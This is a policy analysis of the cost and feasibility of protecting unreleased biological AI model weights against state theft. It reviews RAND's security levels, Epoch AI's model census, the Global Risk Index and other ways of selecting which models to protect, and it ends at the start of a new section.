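# State-Grade Security for Biological AI Models Built by Universities and Startups: Feasibility and Cost

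## Biological AI models, their weights, and the meaning of state-grade security

A biological AI model is trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological molecules or systems. Researchers in medicine, agriculture and manufacturing use these models to predict protein shapes, estimate the effects of mutations and design new enzymes. Most of the models come from university groups, institutes and start-ups, which commonly post them online for anyone to download. A small number may also have misuse-relevant capability, meaning that they could help a person or a government cause biological harm. A developer may decide not to release such a model, but a university laboratory might still be unable to keep it from a foreign intelligence service. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023)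 lists the protection of unreleased models among measures worth exploring, but does not specify how strong that protection should be or what it would cost.

### From a protein's letters to its shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. According to Monash University's *AlphaFold 3* page for its researchers, AlphaFold, an AI model from Google DeepMind, "predicts a protein's 3D structure from its amino acid sequence". It also estimates how reliable the prediction is.

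To train a model of this sort, developers run it on many sequences whose structures laboratories have already measured, compare each prediction with the measurement, and adjust the numbers inside the model to reduce the error. When further rounds bring little improvement, they stop and save these numbers, which are called the weights.

Other biological AI models score mutations, propose new proteins or generate stretches of DNA. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, covers all of these by defining biological AI tools as those trained on biological data and meant to give predictions, insights or designs related to biology. Much of the earlier literature uses the narrower term "biological design tool", which Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, contrasted with large language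 models. A language model such as GPT-4 learns mainly from human writing and answers in sentences, while a biological AI model returns a structure, a score or a sequence. Some protein models use the same techniques as chatbots, but Sandbrink counts a model trained on genetic sequences as biological whatever its architecture.

He also noticed that a few rich companies make the leading general-purpose language models, while most biological models come from scattered developers who publish their work openly. A small number of large biological models come from well-resourced companies. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries.

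### Code, training data and weights

A developer can publish or withhold a finished model's code, weights and training data separately. The code sets out the model's architecture and how to run it. It can't make predictions without the weights, though Carter and Butchello note that code alone may be enough for a reviewer to judge what is new in the method. The training data are the examples the model learned from. Anyone with the code, the data and enough computing power can train a model that performs equally well, so a developer who withholds only the weights is relying on the cost of computing to prevent this.

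A model's weights are the result of its training. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run the model has its full capability. They can copy the model, share it, and fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset to fit it to a task) without anyone else knowing. Weights that anyone may download are called open weights, and the developer cannot recall them once they are released.

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, focused on protecting weights in its study of frontier language models, the most capable of their time. It did so because building such a model from scratch takes a great deal of data, skill and computing (GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train), whereas running stolen weights costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

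For many biological models, that argument is much weaker. Moulange and colleagues calculated that training RoseTTAFold, an openly published model that predicts protein structures, took four weeks on eight graphics processors and cost about $10,000 at September 2023 prices. If the code and data for a model of that size are public, a state has almost no reason to steal the weights. Withholding the weights offers protection only if the training run was expensive or the data are also unavailable. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described biological AI tools as simply a condensed form of their training data. On that view, the small model most worth stealing is one trained on new experimental results that its developer never published.

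AlphaFold 3 shows how a developer can release a model's components on different terms. Google DeepMind has published the code but gives out the weights only on request, at its sole discretion. It also runs a server where people can use the model for non-commercial work without holding the weights, though with a narrower choice of molecules. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024), the code and weights came out on 11 November 2024, with the weights available only to non-commercial organisations. Boston University tells researchers, in the instructions for its computing cluster, that they need the weights, or "model parameters", before the software can predict a structure.

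Other groups have built similar models. *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers the weights of seven related models from MIT, the University of Washington, the Chinese company ByteDance and others, all under open licences. It omits AlphaFold 3's own weights because of Google DeepMind's terms. The seven models may not all perform as well as AlphaFold 3, but securing AlphaFold 3's weights does not prevent access to a near-equivalent that is freely available.

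### Five levels, defined by the attacker

A promise to protect weights "well" is vague, so RAND defined each security level (SL) by the attacker it should stop. It interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, sorted attack operations into five classes by their resources and skill, and set one level for each class.

| Level | What the system should stop | Who is typically behind it |
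|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attacks, of moderate effort or with no fixed target | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority work |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
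| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, including those of the top cyber nations, in operations they can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | The most capable states, in the handful of operations that they put first |

State-grade security means SL4 or SL5, the levels meant to protect against a capable state's intelligence services. The same agency can be the attacker at either level. The levels differ in how badly the agency wants the model, which a developer cannot reliably know in advance.

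Each level has its own list of controls, from multifactor authentication at SL1 to a completely isolated network for stored weights at SL5. Controlled unclassified information is government information that is not secret but that its holders must protect. The US rules for protecting it appear at SL3, one level below state-grade.

RAND says that a system at any of the first four security levels "can likely thwart" the attackers that level addresses, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 not yet possible and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5, the two levels that matter for state-grade security. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system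 could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A regime that requires SL4 or SL5 would therefore rely on a level of security whose probability of stopping an attack nobody has measured.

The scale is also difficult to apply to biology because RAND wrote for large language models. It assumed that their weights run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice, and that customers need the model online at all times, which makes it hard to isolate. Although some biological models are larger, RoseTTAFold's weights consist of only 130 million numbers, called parameters. At four bytes each, they take up about half a gigabyte, and a file that small can leave a university network without attracting much attention. However, a laboratory that uses a model only for its own research has no customers and could run it on a machine with no internet connection. Because the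 levels describe attackers, they still apply to biological models, but the measures needed to reach them may have to change.

The case for securing biological models against states rests on forecasts about who would misuse them. Moulange and colleagues expected the risk to arise first among well-resourced and technically competent actors, such as state-sponsored weapons programmes. Sandbrink likewise argued that biological models would mainly extend what sophisticated actors can do, while language models lower the barriers for everyone. Chan and colleagues noted that states may gain less in relative terms because they can already do so much, but that even a modest gain could matter more to a programme with specialists and laboratories. In 2023 Moulange and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attempt to use such a model to cause harm. A state that can mount an SL5 operation can often train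 its own model too, so the case for state-grade security also depends on there being models that even a state would find hard to reproduce.

### Keeping thieves out, choosing users, limiting the model

Protecting a model can mean three things. Security keeps unauthorized people from obtaining the weights. Managed access determines who is authorized, allowing only vetted users to use or download the model, with stricter vetting for riskier models. Safeguards limit what the model will do for any user.

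Carter and Butchello divide managed access into four risk levels. At the lowest, anyone may have full access. At the highest, a user who wants the full model must be identifiable, have a legitimate affiliation and show a specific project that requires it. The developer can relax these conditions by one step if it instead offers API access, which lets users run the model through a hosted interface without receiving the weights. A secure research environment, where approved researchers work on the model inside a closed computing facility and cannot freely copy it out, falls somewhere between full access and API access.

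Developers can train a language model to refuse a request that looks malicious, but biological models, as Chan and colleagues point out, have no representation of intent and cannot refuse. Developers instead leave sensitive data out of the training set, or screen the inputs and outputs of a hosted model. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), which adapts banks' anti-money-laundering rules to biological AI, separates identity checks from the screening of generated sequences and adds a third layer that monitors for behaviour inconsistent with the user's declared research. Identity checks alone would miss a verified scientist who drifts into misuse, and screening alone could flag an alarming query from an anonymous account but not trace it to a person.

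AlphaFold 3 can illustrate how each aim may be met without the others. It currently has managed access. Google's request form, *AlphaFold 3*, requires accurate details from applicants, limits the weights to non-commercial use and forbids anyone to use a copy that did not come directly from Google. But Monash University tells approved users to copy their weights onto its shared research cluster, and an ordinary university cluster falls far short of SL4. Google also does not screen what those users do with the model there.

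Suppose instead that Google DeepMind had kept the same weights in an isolated vault and let every employee query them for any purpose. It would have had security without managed access or safeguards. Drug companies, which guard their proprietary models for commercial reasons, may be in roughly this position. Or suppose that it had removed sensitive sequences from the training data and then posted the weights publicly. It would have had a safeguard without security or managed access. EvolutionaryScale came close to this with its protein model ESM3. Chan and colleagues report that the training data excluded biosafety-relevant sequences, and Carter and Butchello report that the company offers a smaller version openly for academic research.

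The aims are separable, but two of them depend on the first. Monitoring, output screening and the power to revoke a user's access all assume that the developer still controls the model, and Chan and colleagues conclude that open release makes such safeguards unenforceable. They are equally unenforceable against someone who steals the weights. Even careful vetting of users therefore protects against a state no better than the security of the machine that stores the weights. But securing the weights does not protect against a user who should not have been approved.

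### Four obstacles and a list of 25 measures

Moulange and colleagues presented their paper at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, at a time when governments were drafting rules with large language models in mind. They saw four obstacles to extending such rules to biology:

- Regulators have no agreed way of telling harmful models from permissible ones.
- Controls on computing power, a favourite proposal for language models, miss models that cost so little to train.
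- Development is decentralised and largely non-commercial.
- Strong norms of open-source publication serve science well but let users strip out safety features. Export controls offer little help, because US law largely frees research meant for open publication from them, an exemption known as the fundamental research exclusion.

The third obstacle bears most directly on theft. A regulator would have to track many more developers than the seven companies that first signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in 2023. Countries would have to harmonise their laws, or work might move to the most lenient of them. Agreement on good practice would come slowly. The developers often lack both the money and the expertise for serious cybersecurity, so requiring it could stifle the research.

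The paper's 25 measures fall into six areas, including cybersecurity. Measure 21, "Securing Weights", is two sentences long. It warns that outsiders could steal a closed model's weights or insiders could leak them, and notes that the White House commitments already included investment against both. Securing weights is not among the seven measures the paper picks out as particularly promising. Those seven include user checks and access through hosted models, both of which depend on the weights staying secure, as well as hosting infrastructure that governments would pay for.

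That leaves five questions that evidence can at least partly answer. Which developers hold weights they have not already released? Which of those models are capable enough of enabling misuse, and hard enough to rebuild, to justify protecting them against a state? Would that protection require SL4 or SL5, and could a research group reach either level? Who would pay, and what would oblige a developer to comply? Which experiments, replications and collaborations would stop once access to the weights was restricted?

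## Counting the developers and what they have already released

Before officials can protect unreleased weights, they need to know who holds them. The best starting point is a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in machine learning. In February 2026 its researchers David Atanasov, Niccolò Zanichelli and Jean-Stanislas Denain published *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. The paper shows fairly well who publishes biological models and what they share, but it is a weaker guide to what developers withhold, which a protection regime would have to pay to secure.

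### From 34,000 papers to 1,196 models

The researchers built the list by searching two academic search engines and a chemistry preprint server for papers on nine kinds of model. They adapted these categories from the Global Risk Index, an assessment of biological AI tools by RAND Europe and the Center for Long-Term Resilience. The search returned about 34,000 candidate papers. GPT-5-mini, a small language model, judged whether each was relevant from its title and abstract, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe". The researchers kept the "maybe" papers to avoid losing relevant ones. After a second AI pass over the full texts, another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, extracted each model's name, size, training data, safeguards and terms of access, with supporting quotations from the paper.

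Epoch AI selected 72 "notable" models, using criteria such as more than 100 citations or publication in *Nature* or *Science*, and a researcher checked every field for each. Researchers also checked every entry that reported a safeguard. Everything else about the other 1,124 models comes from AI annotation alone.

The total also includes frontier language models and research agents, which are not biological AI models in the strict sense. The agents are often language models connected to biological databases and software. About 22 of the entries are frontier language models, based on Epoch AI's published percentages, and the other 1,174 or so include some agents.

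The developer's organisation and country are known for only 865 of the models, or about 72%. The missing information for the other 331 is the most awkward gap for a regulator, because nobody can inspect or fund a laboratory they can't name. More manual work could probably close this gap. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* describes an older, smaller dataset, collected mainly through a literature review, that names the organisation for 359 of its 368 models. The dataset's maintainers also merge variant names, such as "University of California, Berkeley" and "Berkeley", which matters even more for counting developers than for counting models.

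### Universities, companies and shared projects

Universities produce the vast majority of the models in the 2026 database, followed by research institutes and then companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that most scientific AI models also come from academic and government institutions, while industry dominates general-purpose AI.

Companies are far more prominent among the 72 notable models, partly because of how the group was selected. It includes frontier language models, perhaps as many as 22 of the 72, and companies make nearly all of those. Epoch AI also treated certain developers as notable in themselves, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta AI, though Harvard, Stanford and MIT were on the same list. Companies' share of important *biological* models is therefore probably lower than their share of the notable group.

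Most of the models come from the United States and China. The United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland form a much smaller second tier, and many other countries contribute a handful each. An American regime could cover a large share of the field but would have no authority over the Chinese share.

Of the 865 models with a known organisation, 249 (29%) involved organisations from more than one country. The true share is probably higher, because Epoch AI records where an organisation has its headquarters, and many organisations employ researchers elsewhere. If partners in two countries each keep a copy of the weights, a security rule that binds only one of them protects very little.

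### What the developers share

Epoch AI recorded separately whether each paper's authors had shared the code, data and weights, so one model can appear in several rows below. The counts are the published percentages multiplied by the total of 1,196 models, and rounding in those percentages could shift most counts by about six models.

| What the developer offers | Share of models | Approximate number |
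|---|---|---|
| Code to run the model | 58% | 694 |
| Training data | 46% | 550 |
| Code to train the model | 28% | 335 |
| Weights | 23% | 275 |
| API access only | 3.8% | 45 |

The last row most resembles the language-model industry, where a company keeps the weights and sells access. Up to 22 of the row's 45 systems could be frontier language models, which would leave as few as 23 hosted systems built for biology. Most safeguards that governments have come to expect from AI companies, such as screening users' requests, only work if the model is hosted, and very few biological models are.

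Subtracting the 275 open-weight models from the total leaves about 920, but the database does not show how many of those still have private weights. Epoch AI told its extraction model to record accessibility only where the paper stated it, and to label a model "unreleased" only where the paper explicitly said so. Otherwise the field stayed blank. A blank may mean that the weights are private, or that the developers posted them without mentioning it in the paper.

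The second explanation probably covers many models. At least 419 have public code for running them but no record of open weights. Since that code can't make predictions without the weights, some developers have presumably put the weights in the same repository. In June 2026, *Biological Foundation Models*, a hand-picked index for working researchers, classed 228 of its 323 entries (71%) as having open code and weights, compared with Epoch AI's 23%. An index meant to help people find usable models will favour open ones, so its figure is probably too high for the whole field.

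The number of biological models whose weights only the developer holds could therefore be a few dozen or several hundred, and a budget based on the wrong guess could be wrong by a factor of ten. Someone would have to check the blanks by hand. If checking each model's repository took 15 minutes, 920 models would take about 230 hours, or six weeks of one person's time. Emailing the authors who had posted nothing would take longer, but the work would still cost much less than securing even one laboratory.

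### Private weights are not secured weights

Even if the check confirms that a group never released its weights, the group may have had no security reason for withholding them. It may have lacked time to prepare the files, or wanted to publish a second paper first. The weights could still be on a shared university cluster, in a student's cloud account or on a collaborator's server. The database has no field for where the weights are or who can read them, so it can't be used to distinguish a model in a locked facility from one in an ordinary home directory.

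Up to 335 of the models have public training code, and a thief could retrain any of them whose data are also public. A census should therefore record whether each model's code and data have been released, as well as its weights.

Evo 2 and ESM3, two of the best-known models in the field, show why each model's entry needs this detail. Evo 2 was trained on DNA sequences and can predict the effects of mutations or generate new DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters and released the weights, the code for training and running the model, and the dataset, as they report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The journal version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), confirms that the release is fully open, so no state needs to steal the weights.

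The team did exclude from Evo 2's training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. In tests, the model predicted such viral sequences poorly, and its scores did not correlate with the measured fitness of proteins from viruses that infect humans. Arc Institute, the non-profit that led the project, describes the exclusion more broadly in its announcement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), as covering "pathogens" that infect humans and other complex organisms. A census should use the paper's narrower description.

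The company EvolutionaryScale offers a smaller version of ESM3 openly for academic research, Carter and Butchello reported, so only the larger version's weights might still need guarding. A register that listed ESM3 simply as "open weights" would be accurate about the smaller version but would miss the larger one.

### How much computing a developer needs

Regulators can look for developers of language models by searching for very large training runs. The size of a run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Among biological models whose developers report enough detail, training runs range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the smallest take roughly one day on one graphics processor and the largest cost several million dollars or more. Even the largest are about a hundredth the size of training runs for frontier language models.

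A worked example makes the lower part of this range more concrete. The DNA model DNABERT took about 25 days to train on eight graphics cards. The older Epoch AI documentation estimates its computing in two ways. One multiplies the training time by the number of cards, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they typically achieve:

25 days × 86,400 seconds × 8 cards × 2.7 × 10^13 FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP

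The other method multiplies six operations by the number of parameters and the number of tokens, or sequence pieces, processed in training, which gives 8.1 × 10^19 FLOP. The two estimates are close enough for this purpose. For the larger version of Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens, the second method gives roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 20,000 times DNABERT's total. That figure is approximate because Evo 2 has an unusual architecture.

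Few groups could train another Evo 2. Arc Institute used more than 2,000 NVIDIA H100 processors for several months, with help from NVIDIA engineers. An official could find projects of that size by asking a few cloud companies and national computing centres. But a group with eight graphics cards can also develop a model, and most models in the database are relatively small, with between tens of millions and a few billion parameters.

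Small models can perform well. Stanford HAI reports that GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed one with 40 billion, and that a protein model with 111 million beat the previous leading methods on a standard benchmark. Developers can also catch up quickly and with less compute. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), Boltz-1 came out six months after AlphaFold 3 with comparable capabilities and used a quarter of the training compute. The following spring's edition (Teran, 2026) adds that AI coding agents are lowering the barriers to computational biology, which should further widen the pool of possible developers.

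A computing threshold would therefore miss some of the most capable models. Epoch AI considers the availability and quality of data a tighter constraint on progress than computing. DNA sequences are abundant, but according to Stanford HAI, measurements of how living systems respond to an intervention are much scarcer, so a census could record which groups hold large unpublished sets of experimental results.

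### Safeguards in 17 biological models

Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 95% of frontier language models (about 21 of 22) and 1.4% of the other models (about 17 of 1,174). About 30 models had a formal risk assessment before release, and 60% of those were frontier language models, which leaves around 12 among the others. An earlier edition of the database, which Villalobos and Atanasov described in 2025, covered just over 360 models and recorded safeguards for fewer than 3%.

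Part of the difference comes from the technology. Developers of frontier language models with safeguards nearly always filter requests or answers while the model is running, but few biological models have a host to do this. Biological models also cannot refuse requests, so safety has to depend mostly on external controls, as Chan and colleagues argue. Leaving sequences out of the training data still has some effect after open release, but anyone with the weights can train the model further on the missing material.

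The 1.4% may also be slightly too low. The extraction model's instructions listed data filtering, testing, risk assessment and technical safety measures as safeguards, but not restrictions on who may use a biological model. A developer whose only safeguard was vetting its users could therefore have been recorded as "none described". Outside the 72 notable models, human reviewers would not have caught this mistake, because they checked only the entries where the extraction model had found a safeguard. A modest undercount would still leave a very large gap between the two groups.

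None of these figures measures security against theft, so a regime should not use the safeguards column to decide which developers are already secure.

### Duplicates, start-ups and abandoned models

Epoch AI prompted its extraction model to list each official size of a model separately, so a family with two sizes can count twice. The right way to count depends on the purpose. An inspector counting the files that need protection should include both versions of ESM3, while a funder counting the laboratories that need help should count EvolutionaryScale once. Fine-tuned versions of a public model such as ESM-2 also inflate the total, although some of them contain new data worth protecting.

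Publication habits create other duplicates. The preprint and journal titles of the Evo 2 paper differ by one letter, "modeling" against "modelling", so software that matches only identical titles would count two papers. The preprint lists eight organisations, including NVIDIA and two other companies, and counting each as a developer would add eight entries for one model. The developers trained Evo 2 on NVIDIA's cloud platform through Amazon Web Services, so the people responsible for the weights did not operate the machines. A register needs one accountable holder for each model and a separate list of everyone with a copy.

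A count of developers is more likely to miss start-ups than to count them twice. A search of papers will not find a company that sells predictions without publishing, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited insight into what biotech and pharmaceutical companies build for their own use. Its researchers also excluded about 165 papers that they would have had to buy individually. The older Epoch AI dataset accepts announcements and news articles as evidence that a model exists, which would catch some start-ups but not those that keep their models secret. Even when a model is known to exist, outsiders cannot easily evaluate capabilities that come from proprietary or state-controlled data, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*.

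Abandoned models cause the opposite problem, because they stay on the list after their developers have moved on. When a doctoral student leaves, a grant ends or a start-up closes, the weights may survive on a backup drive that nobody monitors. The database records when a model came out but not whether anyone still maintains it. Some of these models will be obsolete and safe to delete. A census taker who finds a former student's model should ask the university whether it still has the files, because an email to the student's old address will probably go unanswered.

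Timing is harder to fix, because a census based on papers registers a model only when its developers publish it, and developers who favour open release often post the weights at about the same time. Until then, even the most open group holds weights that nobody else has. *The time window before biological AI spreads* calls for governance of this "embargo window". To identify models during that window, a regime would need information from funders and computing centres, which learn of a project when the group first applies for money or processor time.

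Such a register would itself be worth stealing, because a government list that also recorded where every unreleased model is held and how well it is protected would show a foreign intelligence service which models to target first. Epoch AI removed the information about safeguards from its public database and shares it only with people who have a legitimate interest.

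## Choosing which models to protect

A regime that tried to secure every model in Epoch AI's database would spend most of its money on models that pose little risk or that anyone can already download. Officials can shorten the list by asking three questions about each model, in this order:

1. Does the model have serious misuse-relevant capability?
2. Are its weights still private?
3. Would a capable state gain by stealing the weights, compared with rebuilding the model from public code and data?

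Only a model that gets a "yes" to all three questions is worth state-grade security. Capability comes first because every new model starts with private weights, so privacy can't separate the few that matter from the rest. With a list of older models, an official might do better to check first whether the weights are already public, because looking through a repository takes minutes and judging capability requires experts.

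### From 57 leading tools to at most five

The Global Risk Index, which Toby Webster and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe published in September 2025, has the most useful numbers on capability and openness. According to Zakaria's (2026) webinar slides, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the team defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and collected 1,131 tools through a literature search, expert suggestions and some targeted searching. It then shortlisted 367 with potential frontier capabilities and chose 57 of those to assess in detail.

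The assessors used a fixed set of criteria to judge what each tool could contribute to misuse, then combined that judgment with the tool's maturity and availability into one composite score. According to RAND's project page, *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 tools were rated Red (high concern), 15 were rated Amber (needing case-by-case follow-up), and the other 29 needed no immediate action.

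A Red rating is a reason to test a tool. Zakaria presents the scores as a way to decide which tools deserve deeper study, and recommends urgent hands-on evaluation of the priority ones. Because the ratings don't come from such testing, some Red tools may prove less capable than their published descriptions suggest.

Prunkl, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that 61.5% of the highly rated tools are fully open. The arithmetic is short:

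57 tools assessed → 13 rated Red → 8 of the 13 fully open → at most 5 left to protect

Five is an upper limit because a tool can be less than fully open and still have public weights, for example if its developer withheld only the training data. Some of the five may also be easy to rebuild, so their weights would hardly be worth guarding.

The proportions of tools that were rated Red, and that were both Red and not fully open, can't be applied to Epoch AI's 1,196 models, because Webster's team did not pick the 57 tools at random. The team started from tools with potential frontier capabilities, which probably made Red ratings more common than in the field as a whole. It then picked for variety in tasks, architectures and misuse-relevant capabilities. A tool chosen for variety might represent ten near-identical tools or none, so the proportions can't be applied to the 367 shortlisted tools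 either.

The worldwide total could be higher than five, because the Index, like Epoch AI's database, misses models that nobody has described in public. The list also goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools came out in the 18 months before the research, and the Index is now more than a year old.

An official who wants to check the five will need to ask the Index team which tools they are. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from a weekend hackathon, note that the Index does not identify the tools it assessed, which they take to be a deliberate precaution. They tried to build a substitute list for protein engineering, the category with the most tools in need of immediate action, and found 42 models from American institutions and 11 from British ones in Epoch AI's data. But a list built from public sources is a poor replacement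 for the original. Theirs left out some influential protein models because the database classed them as general-purpose, and others because they were not in the database at all.

### Why a guarded model scores lower

Availability counts towards the Red rating. Zakaria lists "maturity & availability" as part of what the team assessed, and Prunkl and colleagues attribute the high ratings to dangerous capabilities and accessibility together. The slides do not give availability's weight in the composite score.

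Including accessibility in the score makes sense for estimating how likely anyone is to misuse a tool today, but it works badly for deciding what to protect from theft. Suppose two models are equally capable, but one is free to download and the other sits on a company's private server. The private one will tend to score lower because few people can reach it. A regime that relied on the score might then decline to protect it, even though a successful theft would remove the limits on access that lowered its score.

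Well-guarded tools are therefore probably rarer among the 13 Red tools than among equally capable tools in general, and some of the 15 Amber tools may be rated Amber only because they are hard to obtain. Under the extreme assumption that every Amber tool is both highly capable and private, the upper limit would rise from five to 20, which is still manageable. Chan and colleagues also base their risk tiers on a combination of capability, accessibility and the severity of the possible consequences, so their tiers have the same drawback. A funder using either system should ask for the capability judgement separately.

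### NTI's four risk levels

Carter and Butchello keep capability and access apart. In their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the developer first rates the model and then chooses terms of access to suit the rating. The developer begins with a list of misuse scenarios for the relevant type of tool, adapted from the Global Risk Index, and considers how far the model could help someone carry out any of them. Three further factors can raise the level:

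- The developer trained or validated the model on new experimental data that are not public.
- The model can produce working designs that differ greatly from anything found in nature, especially if laboratory tests have confirmed them.
- The model works across a wide range of organisms or their components.

The examples show how the levels are meant to differ. Level 1, the lowest, includes a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules. Level 2 includes a large general model of protein or DNA sequences that hasn't been validated in a laboratory. Level 3 includes a model that designs versions of one virus used in gene therapy and probably wouldn't work for other viruses. Level 4 includes a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new measurements of how variants behave.

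The weakness of this approach is its heavy reliance on judgement. Carter and Butchello say that the field has no established best practice for assigning levels, and they give no rule for combining the three factors. Their Level 2 example is highly generalisable, which should raise its level, but it lacks experimental validation, which lowers it. Two careful developers could easily rate the same model one level apart. Developers also have a reason to choose the lower level, since a higher one brings more work.

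A better assessment would draw on knowledge of how weapons programmes operate, where they get stuck and what other resources they could use. Few academic groups have that knowledge, and Carter and Butchello offer the levels as a substitute when developers can't get it. The developer's own rating would be a reasonable first filter for deciding which models get state-grade security, but someone with access to specialists should confirm any Level 3 or 4 rating before a funder pays for that security.

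Rating one model at a time can also miss what it does in combination with others. In *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience says he expects scientists to send their questions to AI agents that call on many narrow biological tools. A model that seems harmless alone might supply a missing step in such a workflow. But assessors could rule out few models if they had to consider every possible combination, so in practice they would have to consider only the workflows that scientists already use.

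### Selecting by training data

Another approach is to choose models by the data they are trained on. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for pathogen data, numbered 0 to 4. The vast majority of biological data would be at Level 0, with no restrictions. Level 1 covers the sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Level 2 covers data linking viruses that threaten animals to their properties, and Level 3 covers the same kind of data for viruses that infect humans. Level 4 covers measurements showing that a variant is more dangerous than its natural form. These levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar names.

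The proposal assumes that a model's capabilities depend closely on its training data, and some experiments support this. Evo 2 and at least one other model did worse on viruses after their developers left viral data out of the training sets. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on the kind of data its developers had excluded, and it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen.

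Bloomfield and colleagues designed the levels to control access to new data, but officials can also use them to choose which models to protect. An official could ask whether a developer plans to train on Level 3 or Level 4 data, and investigate further only if the answer is yes. The developer knows the answer before training begins, and nobody has to run a risky test to get it. Bloomfield and colleagues make part of this connection themselves. They would forbid anyone to export the raw weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data inside a closed research facility.

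This method would select a small, poorly designed model that learned little from its dangerous data. It would also select many models built for vaccines and outbreak preparation, because defensive research needs the same measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions on data about a pathogen during a major outbreak, when researchers need the data most, but someone would still have to decide separately whether to protect the models trained on those data.

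More seriously, screening by level could miss a dangerous model. The higher levels are based on the assumption that a model needs measurements of how a virus behaves and cannot learn enough from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences without such measurements. If large models become good at this kind of generalisation, the levels will have to change. For now, they are the most practical early screen, provided officials treat a low level as a reason to look less closely and not as proof that the model is safe.

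### Thresholds for computing power

The simplest rule is to select any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 with Executive Order 14148, as Manlangit and colleagues record, so the threshold no longer has legal force.

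A compute threshold is objective, and developers can calculate in advance whether a model will exceed it, but it selects the wrong models. The largest version of Evo 2 used about 22 times the threshold, but its weights are already public. A small group that fine-tuned an open model on unpublished measurements might use thousands of times less compute than the threshold and produce a much more sensitive model. A threshold also misses small models that outperform much larger ones.

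Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the EU's AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as "general-purpose" if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language. ESM3 exceeds that figure but generates proteins rather than language. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings the strictest duties, if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and ESM3 falls below that figure. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model of any size as a systemic risk, and the annex it would consult even mentions biological sequences, but the model must count as general-purpose first.

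Their paper also shows how easily a computing figure can go astray. It gives 1.07 × 10^24 operations for ESM3's smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens of training data. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives a very different answer:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21

The published figure is almost certainly for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the smallest version would fall below even the 10^23 threshold, and a regulator who relied on the paper's figure would wrongly place it above.

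The table sets out the four methods as ways of finding models to protect.

| Method | What the assessor considers | Usable before training? | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Risk Index | Capability, maturity and availability | No, as it covers published tools | Scores guarded models too low |
| NTI's risk levels | Misuse scenarios and three added factors | Provisionally | Relies on the developer's judgement |
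| Biosecurity Data Levels | Type of pathogen data | Yes | Misses models that generalise from ordinary sequences |
| Computing threshold | Operations used in training | Yes | Misses small models trained on rare data |

A sensible regime could use the data levels as an early screen and NTI's factors to examine the models it flags. A computing threshold adds very little to a judgement of capability, though the amount of computing used to train a model helps show what a thief would save by stealing it.

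### What a state would gain by stealing

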